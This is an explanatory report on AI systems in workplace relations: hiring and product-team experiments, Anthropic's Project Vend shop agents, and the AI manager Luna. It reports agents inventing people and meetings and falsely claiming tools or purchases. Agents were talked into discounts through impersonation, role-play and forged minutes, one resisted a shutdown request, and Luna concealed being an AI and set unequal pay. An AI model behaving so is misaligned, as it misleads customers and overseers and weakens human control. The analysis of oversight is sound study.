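Some of the method would carry over to the two teams. Writing privately lets a junior designer criticise the engineering lead without confronting him. The critique round gives outvoted people a second chance to shape the text, and a draft that nobody in the room wrote may be easier to criticise. The 2026 essay suggests that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before the group saw them, a role that would suit a manager who knows the teams.

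The equal vote would be harder to reproduce in a workplace. The machine gives the director's opinion the same weight as the junior designer's, but after the vote the director can still overrule the result or decide who gets promoted. The essay identifies practical uses in school boards, neighbourhood associations and universities, where members often vote anyway. Employees usually can't vote on who manages them, and they may doubt that they are free to reject a statement their manager likes. If so, their endorsement would be weak evidence that they agreed.

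Privacy is also weaker in a group of five colleagues. If one opinion mentions that the team's best designer was away for two weeks, everyone will know who wrote it. People may change what they write because they expect to be identified, or to get the rule they want. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the essay that the system assumes sincere opinions and that people who use it repeatedly may learn to manipulate it. Colleagues would use it repeatedly, and they would have much more at stake than the volunteers did.

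The same people could also lose every time. On national questions, someone in the minority on the voting age may be in the majority on the minimum wage. But in a team of three engineers and two designers, the split may be the same on every question about deadlines. A procedure that is fair for one vote can then give the engineers their way all year, and nobody could detect this from a single statement.

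Finally, someone has to choose the question. If the manager asks, "How can we make sure designs arrive on time?", every candidate statement will start from the design team's lateness, and the late changes to the requirements may appear only as a minority critique. The designers would have to challenge the question before the machine wrote anything, but the procedure DeepMind tested has no step for that.

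## Job interviews and product teams: two field experiments in companies

Unlike the tests of the Habermas Machine, two field experiments took place in real companies, where people were randomly assigned to interact with AI or not. In one, an AI interviewed applicants for call-centre jobs, and in the other, AI helped employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) develop products. Both measured what happens when software takes over part of a conversation that people used to have with each other, though neither involved settling a quarrel.

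### An AI interviewer for call-centre jobs

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. A human recruiter interviewed applicants in the first group, an AI voice agent interviewed those in the second by phone, and those in the third could choose. The AI told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision.

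Recruiters and the AI followed the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics, including commuting, shift work, career goals and earlier jobs. Both could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a 30-minute test of English and reasoning. Finally, a recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to offer a job.

| Share of all applicants assigned | AI interviewer | Human interviewer | Relative difference |
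|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | +12% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% | +17% |

These figures come from the August 2025 version. In the latest revision, dated September 2026, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report the same 12 per cent rise in offers and find no decline in the productivity of the people hired. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) puts the newer estimate for one-month retention at 18 per cent.

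The percentages look large partly because few applicants got a job. For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still in the job a month later, which is a useful gain for a firm that handles tens of thousands of applications. The estimate is cautious because the AI's figures include applicants who refused to talk to it and calls that broke down.

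In both groups, 82 per cent of those who began work were still there after a month. The group interviewed by AI had higher overall retention because more of its applicants received offers, and because more of those who accepted an offer turned up, passed the final checks and began work (73 against 69 per cent). Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, describes the retention gain as applying to people who had accepted an offer and started the job, but the paper's own counts do not support this. The equal rates still count in the AI's favour, because they suggest that recruiters had not filled the extra places with weaker matches.

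The firm's recruiters had not expected this. When asked to predict the results, 61 per cent thought the AI's interviews would be worse. For retention, 48 per cent thought it would be lower and only 13 per cent thought it would be higher.

### Why the AI's interviews led to more offers

Jabarian and Henkel used a language model to sort transcripts for about 34,000 applications. The median AI interview covered nine of the 14 topics, compared with five for the median human interview. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. In the human interviews, offers were more common when there was more back-and-forth and the applicant used a richer vocabulary, and less common when the applicant asked many questions or gave many short signals of agreement. The AI's interviews had more of the features associated with more offers and less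 of those associated with fewer offers.

In the 2026 version, the researchers call the AI's advantage "controlled variance". Dozens of recruiters with different habits and moods will interview similar applicants differently, so some of the difference between two transcripts comes from the recruiters, which makes the applicants harder to compare. The AI asked everyone about the same topics but adapted its follow-up questions to their answers.

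The transcripts also support a simpler explanation. Recruiters cut short about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant did not meet some requirement, such as living close enough to the site, while the AI did so in about 7 per cent. A busy recruiter has good reason to end an unpromising call, but an AI can easily carry on, and some applicants may have recovered from a poor start. Longer interviews would cover more topics even if the AI were no better at asking questions.

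The experiment cannot fully separate the AI's skill from the way the firm divided the work. Recruiters judged the applicants they interviewed themselves, but when the AI did the interview, a recruiter judged a conversation he or she had not taken part in. No group had one recruiter interview and a different one judge, so part of the effect might come from splitting the two tasks. Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They scored those slightly higher, at 2.01 out of 3 on average against 1.90 for their own, entirely because fewer applicants got the lowest score and more got the middle one. The AI may have drawn out better answers, or recruiters may judge weak applicants less harshly when they have not just spent ten minutes interviewing them.

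The later outcomes are evidence that recruiters were not simply being lenient, because overly generous offers should have led to more early departures. But outcomes exist only for the people the firm hired, so nobody can tell from these data which group of rejected applicants included more people who would have done well.

### The AI talked and people judged

Nobody approved the AI's questions before it asked them, so it conducted the interviews without close supervision. Recruiters still decided whom to hire, using a transcript, a recording and test scores. The AI gave them no verdict that they could simply accept, unlike the risk ratings given to the Durham police officers.

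The recruiters do seem to have used their own judgement. Jabarian and Henkel estimated how much weight recruiters gave each piece of evidence, using data from applicants who came to a recruitment site in person. When a recruiter had done the interview, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points. When the AI had done it, the same increase added about 7 points. Recruiters trusted interviews they had not heard for themselves a little less and relied more on an independent English test, although the shift towards the test was less certain statistically.

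Human judgement also became the bottleneck. Among remote applicants who went on to start a job, the median wait for contact was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 days without it. But the median time from interview to decision was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. Hiring took 22 days in total with the AI and 19 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .06). The firm could remove the delay by hiring more reviewers or by letting the AI decide, as an AI manager in San Francisco has done with staff for its shop. Letting the AI decide could run into legal limits on automated employment decisions, and it would remove the human decision that was part of the process the experiment tested.

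Money creates a similar temptation. Jabarian and Henkel estimate the number of interviews after which the AI pays for itself as

break-even number = set-up cost / (cost of a human interview − cost of an AI interview)

If setting up the AI costs $10,000, a human interview costs $2.48 and an AI interview costs $1.30, the AI recovers its set-up cost after about 8,500 interviews. At $3.03 per interview, the highest AI price considered, it never does so at Philippine wages. In a high-wage country, where a human interview is estimated to cost $6.37, it does so after about 3,000 interviews even at that AI price. These are rough estimates rather than figures from the firm's accounts, and they exclude the cost of slower decisions.

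The manager could try the same split on the missed deadline. An AI would interview the design lead and the engineering lead separately, ask both about the same events and give her two full transcripts. She would learn more than she does from two angry visits to her office. But each lead has something to hide, unlike a call-centre applicant, who wants the recruiter to know about his experience. The manager would also have no equivalent of the English test to rely on if she doubted the transcripts.

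### What applicants chose and complained about

In the group that could choose, 78 per cent of those who made a choice picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the AI could call at any hour, including straight after the invitation. People who chose the AI had lower average test scores than those who chose a recruiter, both in English (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6) and in reasoning (47.5 against 49.8 out of 100).

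About 5 per cent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine, and another 7 per cent failed for technical reasons. In *Better Together* (2025), which reports hiring experiments on a recruitment platform, only 1,108 of 4,323 invited applicants completed an AI interview. That interview took 30 to 40 minutes, compared with 10 to 20 for a full interview in the Philippines. *Better Together* points out that completing it may be a sign that someone wants the job more.

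Applicants who answered the Philippine firm's survey were about equally likely to recommend the firm after either kind of interview and rated the two as equally fair, but they found the AI less natural to talk to. In the human group, 5.98 per cent said the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 3.30 per cent in the AI group. That difference is encouraging, but it rests on fewer than 100 reports, and only 14 per cent of the people invited completed the survey. It also reflects how applicants felt about the interview, not who got the job. Average figures can also hide unequal treatment. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2026 audit by Galdón-Clavell of a partly automated public employment service, where there were gaps by age and salary despite overall equality between groups.

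Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a follow-up that found drawbacks to letting applicants choose their interviewer. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built a model from the same experiment. In their model, applicants choose the interviewer with whom they expect to look better, so an employer can learn something about them from their choice. If the employer ignores this information, applicants gain, but the firm hires more people who do not suit the job. If the employer uses it, hiring becomes more accurate, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random, even when applicants know that their choice counts.

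These results come from a model and simulations, and the experiment did not show recruiters punishing anyone for choosing the AI. The reasoning could still apply elsewhere in a company. If staff could take a dispute to either an AI or a person, a manager might wonder why an engineering lead chose the person.

The hiring results come from entry-level jobs in one industry and one country, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns against applying the figures to other settings. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as the firm's chief AI economist, and the firm renewed its research partnership with him for five years.

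### A day of product development at Procter & Gamble

The second experiment looked at colleagues from departments that have to cooperate, unlike the two people in a job interview, who usually don't know each other and may never speak again. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues report on 791 P&G professionals who each spent a day in a virtual workshop between May and July 2024. The 2025 working paper gives the number as 776, counting only those who also completed all the surveys.

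Early product ideas at P&G usually come from very small groups of commercial and research and development (R&D) staff. Managers told the researchers that difficulty finding time to meet and cultural differences between the two sides could hurt this work. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in a pair of one commercial and one R&D employee, with or without a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Those given the tool first had an hour of training. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit, and the best proposals would go to its leaders.

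Experts who did not know which group a proposal came from rated its quality from 1 to 10. Participants rated their emotions before and after the task. Except in the last column, the table shows differences from people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations of those people's scores.

| | Quality | Positive emotions | Negative emotions | Proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
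| Alone, no AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 | 9.5% |
| Alone with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised quality by about 0.15 standard deviations, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .24). Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare this with the gain of 0.37 standard deviations for people working alone. They roughly estimate that about 40 per cent of the lone worker's gain is help that a pair would also get, and the other 60 per cent replaces something a colleague would have provided. They call this estimate indicative, since pairs and individuals used the AI differently.

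Proposals written with AI were also much longer (roughly 890 words for individuals, against 380 without AI), and their length might have impressed the raters. But longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI, and the AI groups' ideas were already better at the first stage, before anyone had written a full proposal.

People who used AI reported more enthusiasm, energy and excitement after the task, and less anxiety, frustration and distress. For pairs, the drop in negative emotions was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds. Participants reported these feelings at the end of one unusual day with a new tool, and their reports do not show how colleagues felt about each other.

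### When commercial and technical staff propose the same things

The finding closest to organisational dynamics is that when commercial and R&D staff worked alone with AI, raters gave the two groups similar scores for how technical their proposals were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people who worked alone without AI, commercial staff proposed more market-oriented ideas and R&D staff more technical ones. For those who worked alone with AI, the quality of an idea did not depend on how technical it was.

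Similarly, the pairs' proposals tended to fall into two clusters, one technical and one commercial, when they worked without AI, but spread around a single middle when they used it. The bimodality coefficient, which measures this pattern, was 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it. By convention, values above about 0.555 suggest two clusters, so the pairs without AI were only just above that value. Dell'Acqua and colleagues think that the more influential partner's view probably prevailed in the pairs without AI, and that AI made the partners' contributions more balanced.

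If that is right, AI changed how two departments influenced each other without anyone asking it to manage people. But the evidence for this influence is indirect, because it comes from the finished proposals and not from who deferred to whom in the discussion. Many participants also kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text. Two people who submit mostly GPT-4's writing will produce similar proposals whether or not either has learned about the other's field, so an R&D employee whose proposal covers the market may not understand it any better than before.

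AI may have weakened one part of teamwork, choosing the best idea. Each participant or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose the idea that the experts rated highest about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for the AI groups. The AI groups' chosen ideas were still better on average, because all five of their ideas were better to begin with. The researchers suggest that the AI may have affirmed whatever people showed it, whereas a colleague would have raised objections. That fits the evidence on sycophancy in advice about quarrels. However, people with AI were about nine percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, so any flattery did not make them more confident overall. They may simply have known the ideas less well because they had not worked them out themselves.

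### Fewer reasons to ask a colleague

The effect was especially clear for employees who rarely develop products. Without AI, pairing them up barely improved their work (+0.02 standard deviations). Working alone with AI, they improved by 0.32 standard deviations and matched teams that included at least one person who did this work regularly. A junior employee in that position has less need to ask someone senior for help.

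This partly benefits the company. The senior colleague saves an afternoon, and nobody has to schedule a meeting. An employee who is afraid of looking ignorant can ask the AI a basic question. If two departments get on badly, less contact might even reduce friction.

The loss is harder to measure, because colleagues exchange more than answers. Suppose the design lead uses an AI to draft a release plan that allows for engineering's needs. The AI can list what engineers usually need, and the plan might look more balanced than one she wrote alone. But if she had asked the engineering lead about the dates, he might have mentioned that a programmer was leaving. He would also be more likely to keep to dates he had helped set. The P&G experts could judge whether a proposal was balanced, but nobody had to carry it out with the other department afterwards.

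People also learn whom they can rely on by consulting colleagues, and they use that knowledge when something goes wrong. The partners in P&G's workshop worked together for one day, and most barely knew each other. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that established teams may respond differently, and that less friction may harm creative work over time because disagreement can push people to explore further. Neither their study nor Jabarian and Henkel's tracked trust, power or conflict among colleagues over several months.

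*The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a 2025 laboratory study, also led by Dell'Acqua, in which teams did worse with an AI that was better than people at the task, because trust fell and coordination broke down. This need not contradict the P&G result, since people at P&G could use or ignore the AI's suggestions and finish a proposal without having to predict what the AI would do next. Teams that have to coordinate their actions with an AI face a different problem, which would also arise in an office where an AI agent had its own tasks. The paper also cites Beane's 2019 ethnographic study, which observed surgeons at work and found that they coped with surgical robots by learning in unofficial ways while trying to protect their status. A one-day workshop would probably miss that kind of adjustment.

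The P&G results also give companies a reason to keep colleagues talking to each other. Pairs with AI produced proposals in the top tenth about twice as often as individuals with AI, although the difference was not quite significant (p = .06). Pairs without AI were best at choosing among their own ideas. A company could therefore let staff draft ideas with AI, then have two colleagues from different departments choose between them without it. No group in the experiment was told to work this way, so this remains a guess. Gifts from P&G helped fund the Harvard institute behind the research, and one researcher had previously been a paid consultant to the company, so repeating the experiment at another firm would be more useful.

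## The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office and the staff who bargained with it

Recruiters made the final decision in the Philippine hiring experiment, and people at Procter & Gamble chose what to submit. Project Vend left more to the AI. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests the safety of AI systems, had an agent run a small shop for Anthropic's employees in San Francisco, who could bargain with it. Refusing a colleague a discount is a small problem between people, because the two sides want different things and the colleague can keep asking.

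### How the shop worked

Anthropic's *Project Vend* report of June 2025 covers the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of Anthropic's language models. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

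Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, reordered goods and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging app. It could also search the web. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Andon Labs also restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The shop's full history would not have fitted in Claudius's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can process at once, so it kept notes on its balance, expected cash flow and other details.

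By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven such machines in the offices of several companies. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), its staff could still read almost every conversation with customers, and a person completed the final step of each purchase. People closely supervised the purchases but only watched as the agents offered prices and discounts and made promises.

### Failures in dealing with people

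Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone wanted, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But employees talked it into issuing discount codes, and many others then got it to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee's light-hearted request for a cube had started a fashion for metal objects. Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost, and the shop's sharpest loss came from buying many cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

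One employee asked Claudius why it offered Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, a person who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded a meeting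 with them that never took place, in which it had supposedly learned that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. After telling employees this, it went back to normal.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. It was mostly funny in a shop, but an agent handling the missed deadline could do more damage by inventing a conversation in which the design lead agreed to an earlier date, because the engineering lead would have no reason to doubt the claim.

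The agents also believed people who falsely claimed authority. At first, Andon Labs' software showed its agents only the names of Slack users, so some customers copied an Andon employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got one, because a person still had to complete the purchase.

In the second phase, employees voted on a name for a new AI manager, according to Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up report, *Project Vend*. One employee claimed that an entire part of the company had chosen "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The employee then proposed "Big Mihir" instead. Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now the elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to remove him from the post.

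### Did training for helpfulness cause it?

Anthropic speculated in June that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made the agent far too willing to agree to requests. By December the company suspected that this was behind many of the problems. An assistant trained on people's preferences normally serves whoever is typing, but in a shop that person is the other party to the deal. A model that still acts like an assistant will treat a request for a discount as a reason to give one.

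Andon Labs offers some support for this. It ran agents on six language models and described them all as very sycophantic. They gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly ruled them out. One agent sold $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these, it agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It also offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone questioned the finances, the agent estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance, then cancelled the orders.

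The agents' tendency to please customers also seems to have led to false statements. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon basket for a person to approve, and maintained the claim when an Andon employee challenged it. Andon Labs reports that almost all the deception it found involved making something up to please a customer. Reminding an agent of its profit goal helped counter such requests.

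Still, nobody ran the shop with an otherwise identical model without this training, so this cause is only suspected. The training also explains some of Claudius's mistakes poorly. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. An agent that put pleasing customers first would have ordered it. Claudius also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. Helpfulness explains the discounts well, but poor tools and limited memory may explain just as much of the other mistakes.

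### Better tools and more shops

The second phase used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, and could always see what it had paid for each item. It could compare suppliers on their own websites and send payment links to collect money before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

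Business improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. A separate agent designed T-shirts, hats and other company merchandise, and many of these items sold at a decent profit. Anthropic partly credits the clear division of work, which left Claudius to sell food and drink.

The company kept changing the set-up and had no unchanged shop for comparison, so the results do not show how much each change contributed. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement.

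Staff had moved on to other tricks. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and its AI manager were ready to go ahead when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and a colleague pointed out that the pay was well below California's minimum wage.

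In both cases, a colleague who had seen the exchange caught the error. If the engineering lead and an agent discussed the missed deadline privately, no colleague would see the exchange.

### An AI manager over the AI shopkeeper

The AI manager, called Seymour Cash, was meant to put more pressure on Claudius to perform. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel for the two agents. Seymour told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. The arrangement was structured as close supervision, with an AI as the supervisor.

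| What Anthropic counted | Change or result with the AI manager |
|---|---|
| Discounts | About 80% fewer |
| Items given away | Half as many |
| Refunds | Three times as many |
| Store credits | Twice as many |
| Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently | About eight approved for each one refused |

The shop gave fewer discounts under its manager, Seymour, but refunds and store credits replaced some of them, and these also cost the shop revenue. Seymour refused more than 100 requests for leniency and approved eight times as many, or nearly 90 per cent of the total. Anthropic does not give the value of these concessions, so their net effect is unclear. The company thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour.

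The problem was what the manager, Seymour, approved. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and, as Anthropic points out, shared many of its blind spots. It praised the illegal onion contract as brilliant. In one message about a quarterly sales target of $15,000, it miscalculated the amount remaining by about $64. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic stopped this with firmer instructions. Disobedience was probably not the problem, since in a similar deployment with a chief executive and two agents below it, Andon Labs saw no case in months of an agent overruling or sidestepping the chief executive.

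This was only one manager, and it was supervising a copy of its own model. A different model might have done better, and stricter instructions might have helped, as they did with the checking module in Bergen and Kraus's AI mediator. But better judgement does not help much if the supervisor has only the worker's account. Andon Labs describes this limitation in its separate AI monitors, which read short stretches of conversation and often can't tell whether an agent's statements are true. A human manager could have asked the department concerned whether it had really voted for "Big Dawg".

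### What the checklist did

Anthropic says fixed procedures were among the changes that helped most, and describes this as rediscovering that bureaucracy matters. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to look up the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices went up and the waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic gives no separate figure for the effect.

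The checklist was better timed than the manager, Seymour, because it made Claudius look for facts outside the conversation before promising anything. Seymour ruled on requests only after a customer had persuaded Claudius to pass them on. Payment links helped for a similar reason, since a customer who has paid in advance can't later persuade the shop to give up the money.

A company could write similar rules for an agent that deals with disputes. The agent might have to read both leads' accounts before saying anything about blame, and confirm with the director before acting on a claim that the director agreed to a new date. The agent could follow both rules without judging who is honest. But procedures cover only what someone has foreseen, and a person writing a checklist for a snack shop would not have thought to include onion contracts.

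### The newsroom

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let journalists try the same kind of machine for three weeks. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, describes the trial. The first version again ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claudius began with a balance of $1,000. When only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, it was strict. It said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions and turned down requests for cigarettes.

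Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a two-hour event with everything free. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, told it that it had broken a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. When he demanded that it stop charging for goods, it set all prices to zero. Around the same time, it ordered a PlayStation, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

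In this version Stern had to approve every purchase, so she presumably consented to the PlayStation and the fish. An approval step protects a business only if the approver wants to protect it. Stern was there to find out what the machine would do, and her colleagues were enjoying themselves.

The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, had Seymour Cash as its manager, and could place orders of up to $80 without approval. For a while it rejected price cuts and special requests. Long came back with a forged document that included fun in the shop's mission, and with invented minutes recording a board decision to suspend Seymour's powers and all sales for profit.

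Claudius told Seymour that the minutes looked like fraud. Seymour replied that Long must get one of four named people to confirm the meeting, and that Seymour would keep its authority until then. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's decision anyway, and everything was free again.

The agents had recognised the deception and thought of a sensible check, but did not stick to it. Helpfulness alone is a poor explanation for this. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up, which makes it easier for a model to lose track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it offers to customers. The proposed check was still weak, because the forged minutes had named people in the Slack channel as board members, and those people were customers who stood to gain from free snacks.

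### Claims of success in 2026

Anthropic does not appear to have published a report on a third phase by October 2026. Andon Labs has since opened a shop and a café with human employees. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that within six months the office machine was doing so well that it became a bit boring. Petersson now doubts that people could do much better. The article gives no sales or profit figures to support these claims, and Petersson's company builds these systems.

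*Fortune*, the business magazine that published the article, also had about 25 of its journalists test an Andon agent called Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. They immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior *Fortune* staff. Vendo did better than the newsroom's machine, but a single letter is a much milder test than three weeks of pressure from 70 people.

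Vendo failed in a more ordinary way, losing track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once. It also recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

One journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a person, and it refused. Refusing a customer may be correct, because otherwise a rival or a prankster could switch the agent off. But refusing someone entitled to stop it would defeat the purpose of human supervision, and the *Fortune* test did not show whether the agent could tell such a person from a customer.

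### People learn how to get what they want

In the newsroom, the same model that had ruled out buying a PlayStation bought one after Stern let more people in. A test with only the first handful of colleagues would have made it look reliable. Andon Labs' machines usually faced several attempts a day to trick or manipulate the agent. People who want something from a decision-maker try different approaches, remember what worked and tell each other. A trial with cooperative users leaves out this learning, so it overstates how reliable an agent will be once its decisions matter to people.

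The problem may be less severe outside these shops, because many of the customers worked at AI companies and treated the machine as a game. Andon Labs concedes that this made the shops somewhat less realistic. Few people would write 140 messages for a free bag of crisps unless they enjoyed it, and an employee who forged board minutes to deceive a human manager would risk dismissal.

On the other hand, a dispute at work gives people stronger reasons to try to influence the agent. The engineering lead's annual review may depend on who gets the blame for the missed deadline. Without forging anything, he can leave out his programmer's planned resignation, mention that the director is on his side, and ask again next week in different words. If the agent handles several disputes, staff will also learn which complaints it takes seriously and phrase theirs accordingly.

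The shop's owners could see from its accounts when Claudius had given too much away, but a company would have no such record to show that an agent had wrongly taken the engineering lead's side. Before using the agent on real disputes, the company could ask some employees to try to win unfair rulings from it in invented ones. It would have to repeat the test, because staff would keep learning how to sway the agent afterwards.

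## The San Francisco shop where an AI manages the staff

Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, could refuse a customer a discount but had no power over anyone's job. Andon Labs gave that power to another agent, Luna, in April 2026, when the company opened Andon Market in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. Luna hires the shop's staff, plans their shifts and deals with lateness. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models and is unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On 14 August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. As far as the company knew, no AI boss had done this before.

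### What Luna controlled and what people kept

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It sees the shop through security cameras and communicates by email and phone. Customers who want to buy something pick up a wired telephone and talk to Luna.

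Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works at the shop. It guarantees their pay and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Andon Labs staff handled the permits and approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that a guardrail system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule, so that company staff can step in through Slack. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, separates the decisions Luna makes alone from those it takes to its "Board".

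The shop therefore combines two degrees of supervision. A person must approve large purchases, while Luna's shift plans and messages to employees go ahead unless someone notices a problem. The second kind of supervision works best when the agent does something forbidden. It may miss cases where the agent should have acted and didn't, and failing to act turned out to be Luna's main weakness as a manager.

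### Hiring after one short call

Luna advertised the jobs on the website Indeed and held about 20 interviews with its camera off. The calls lasted five to 15 minutes, and Luna offered some applicants work after a single call. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Luna both interviewed the applicants and decided whom to hire, whereas in the Philippine call-centre experiment an AI asked the questions and a recruiter made the decision.

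Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. When one remarked that the camera was off, it replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" It said it had left this out of the job advertisement because the information would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". But if the information would deter applicants, they presumably care about it, which is a reason to tell them early. The AI interviewer in the Philippines told applicants it was an AI and lost only about one interview in 20 as a result. Luna might have lost more, since taking a job under an AI is a bigger step than being interviewed by one for ten minutes.

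The magazine SUCCESS reports that Luna set pay $2 an hour lower for the women it hired than for the man. With so few employees, experience or the type of work might explain the difference, but an employer would still want to check it before the first payday. If people reviewed Luna's decisions only when someone complained, the women would have to find out what their colleague earned before they could raise the issue.

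### Running the shop from day to day

SFist (2026), a local news site, reported that Luna got the shop ready for its opening day but forgot to schedule any staff. The Next Web reported instead that Luna lost the staff rota the day after the opening and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

Luna could also be strict. While reviewing security camera footage, it saw an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour, and it updated the staff handbook. A human manager might have done the same, or might have let it pass because there was nobody to serve. The incident also shows that Luna acts on what is immediately visible, such as a phone in an image. Noticing a pattern of lateness requires keeping count of past shifts and comparing them with a rule.

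Luna was much more generous with people who asked it for something. Andon Labs reported that Luna and Mona, an agent that runs the company's café in Stockholm, together approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warning for 27 unexcused late arrivals. These figures come from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's report on the dismissal. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* adds that Luna granted days off even when this meant closing the shop.

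This kind of generosity can also hurt the employee. Luna once approved shifts on all seven days of the week, which may have broken California's labour rules and can entitle a worker to extra pay. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), which cites the German magazine Der Spiegel, Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless employees watched out for it themselves. The employees whom the law is meant to protect then have to catch violations, and some may not know the rules or may want the extra hours.

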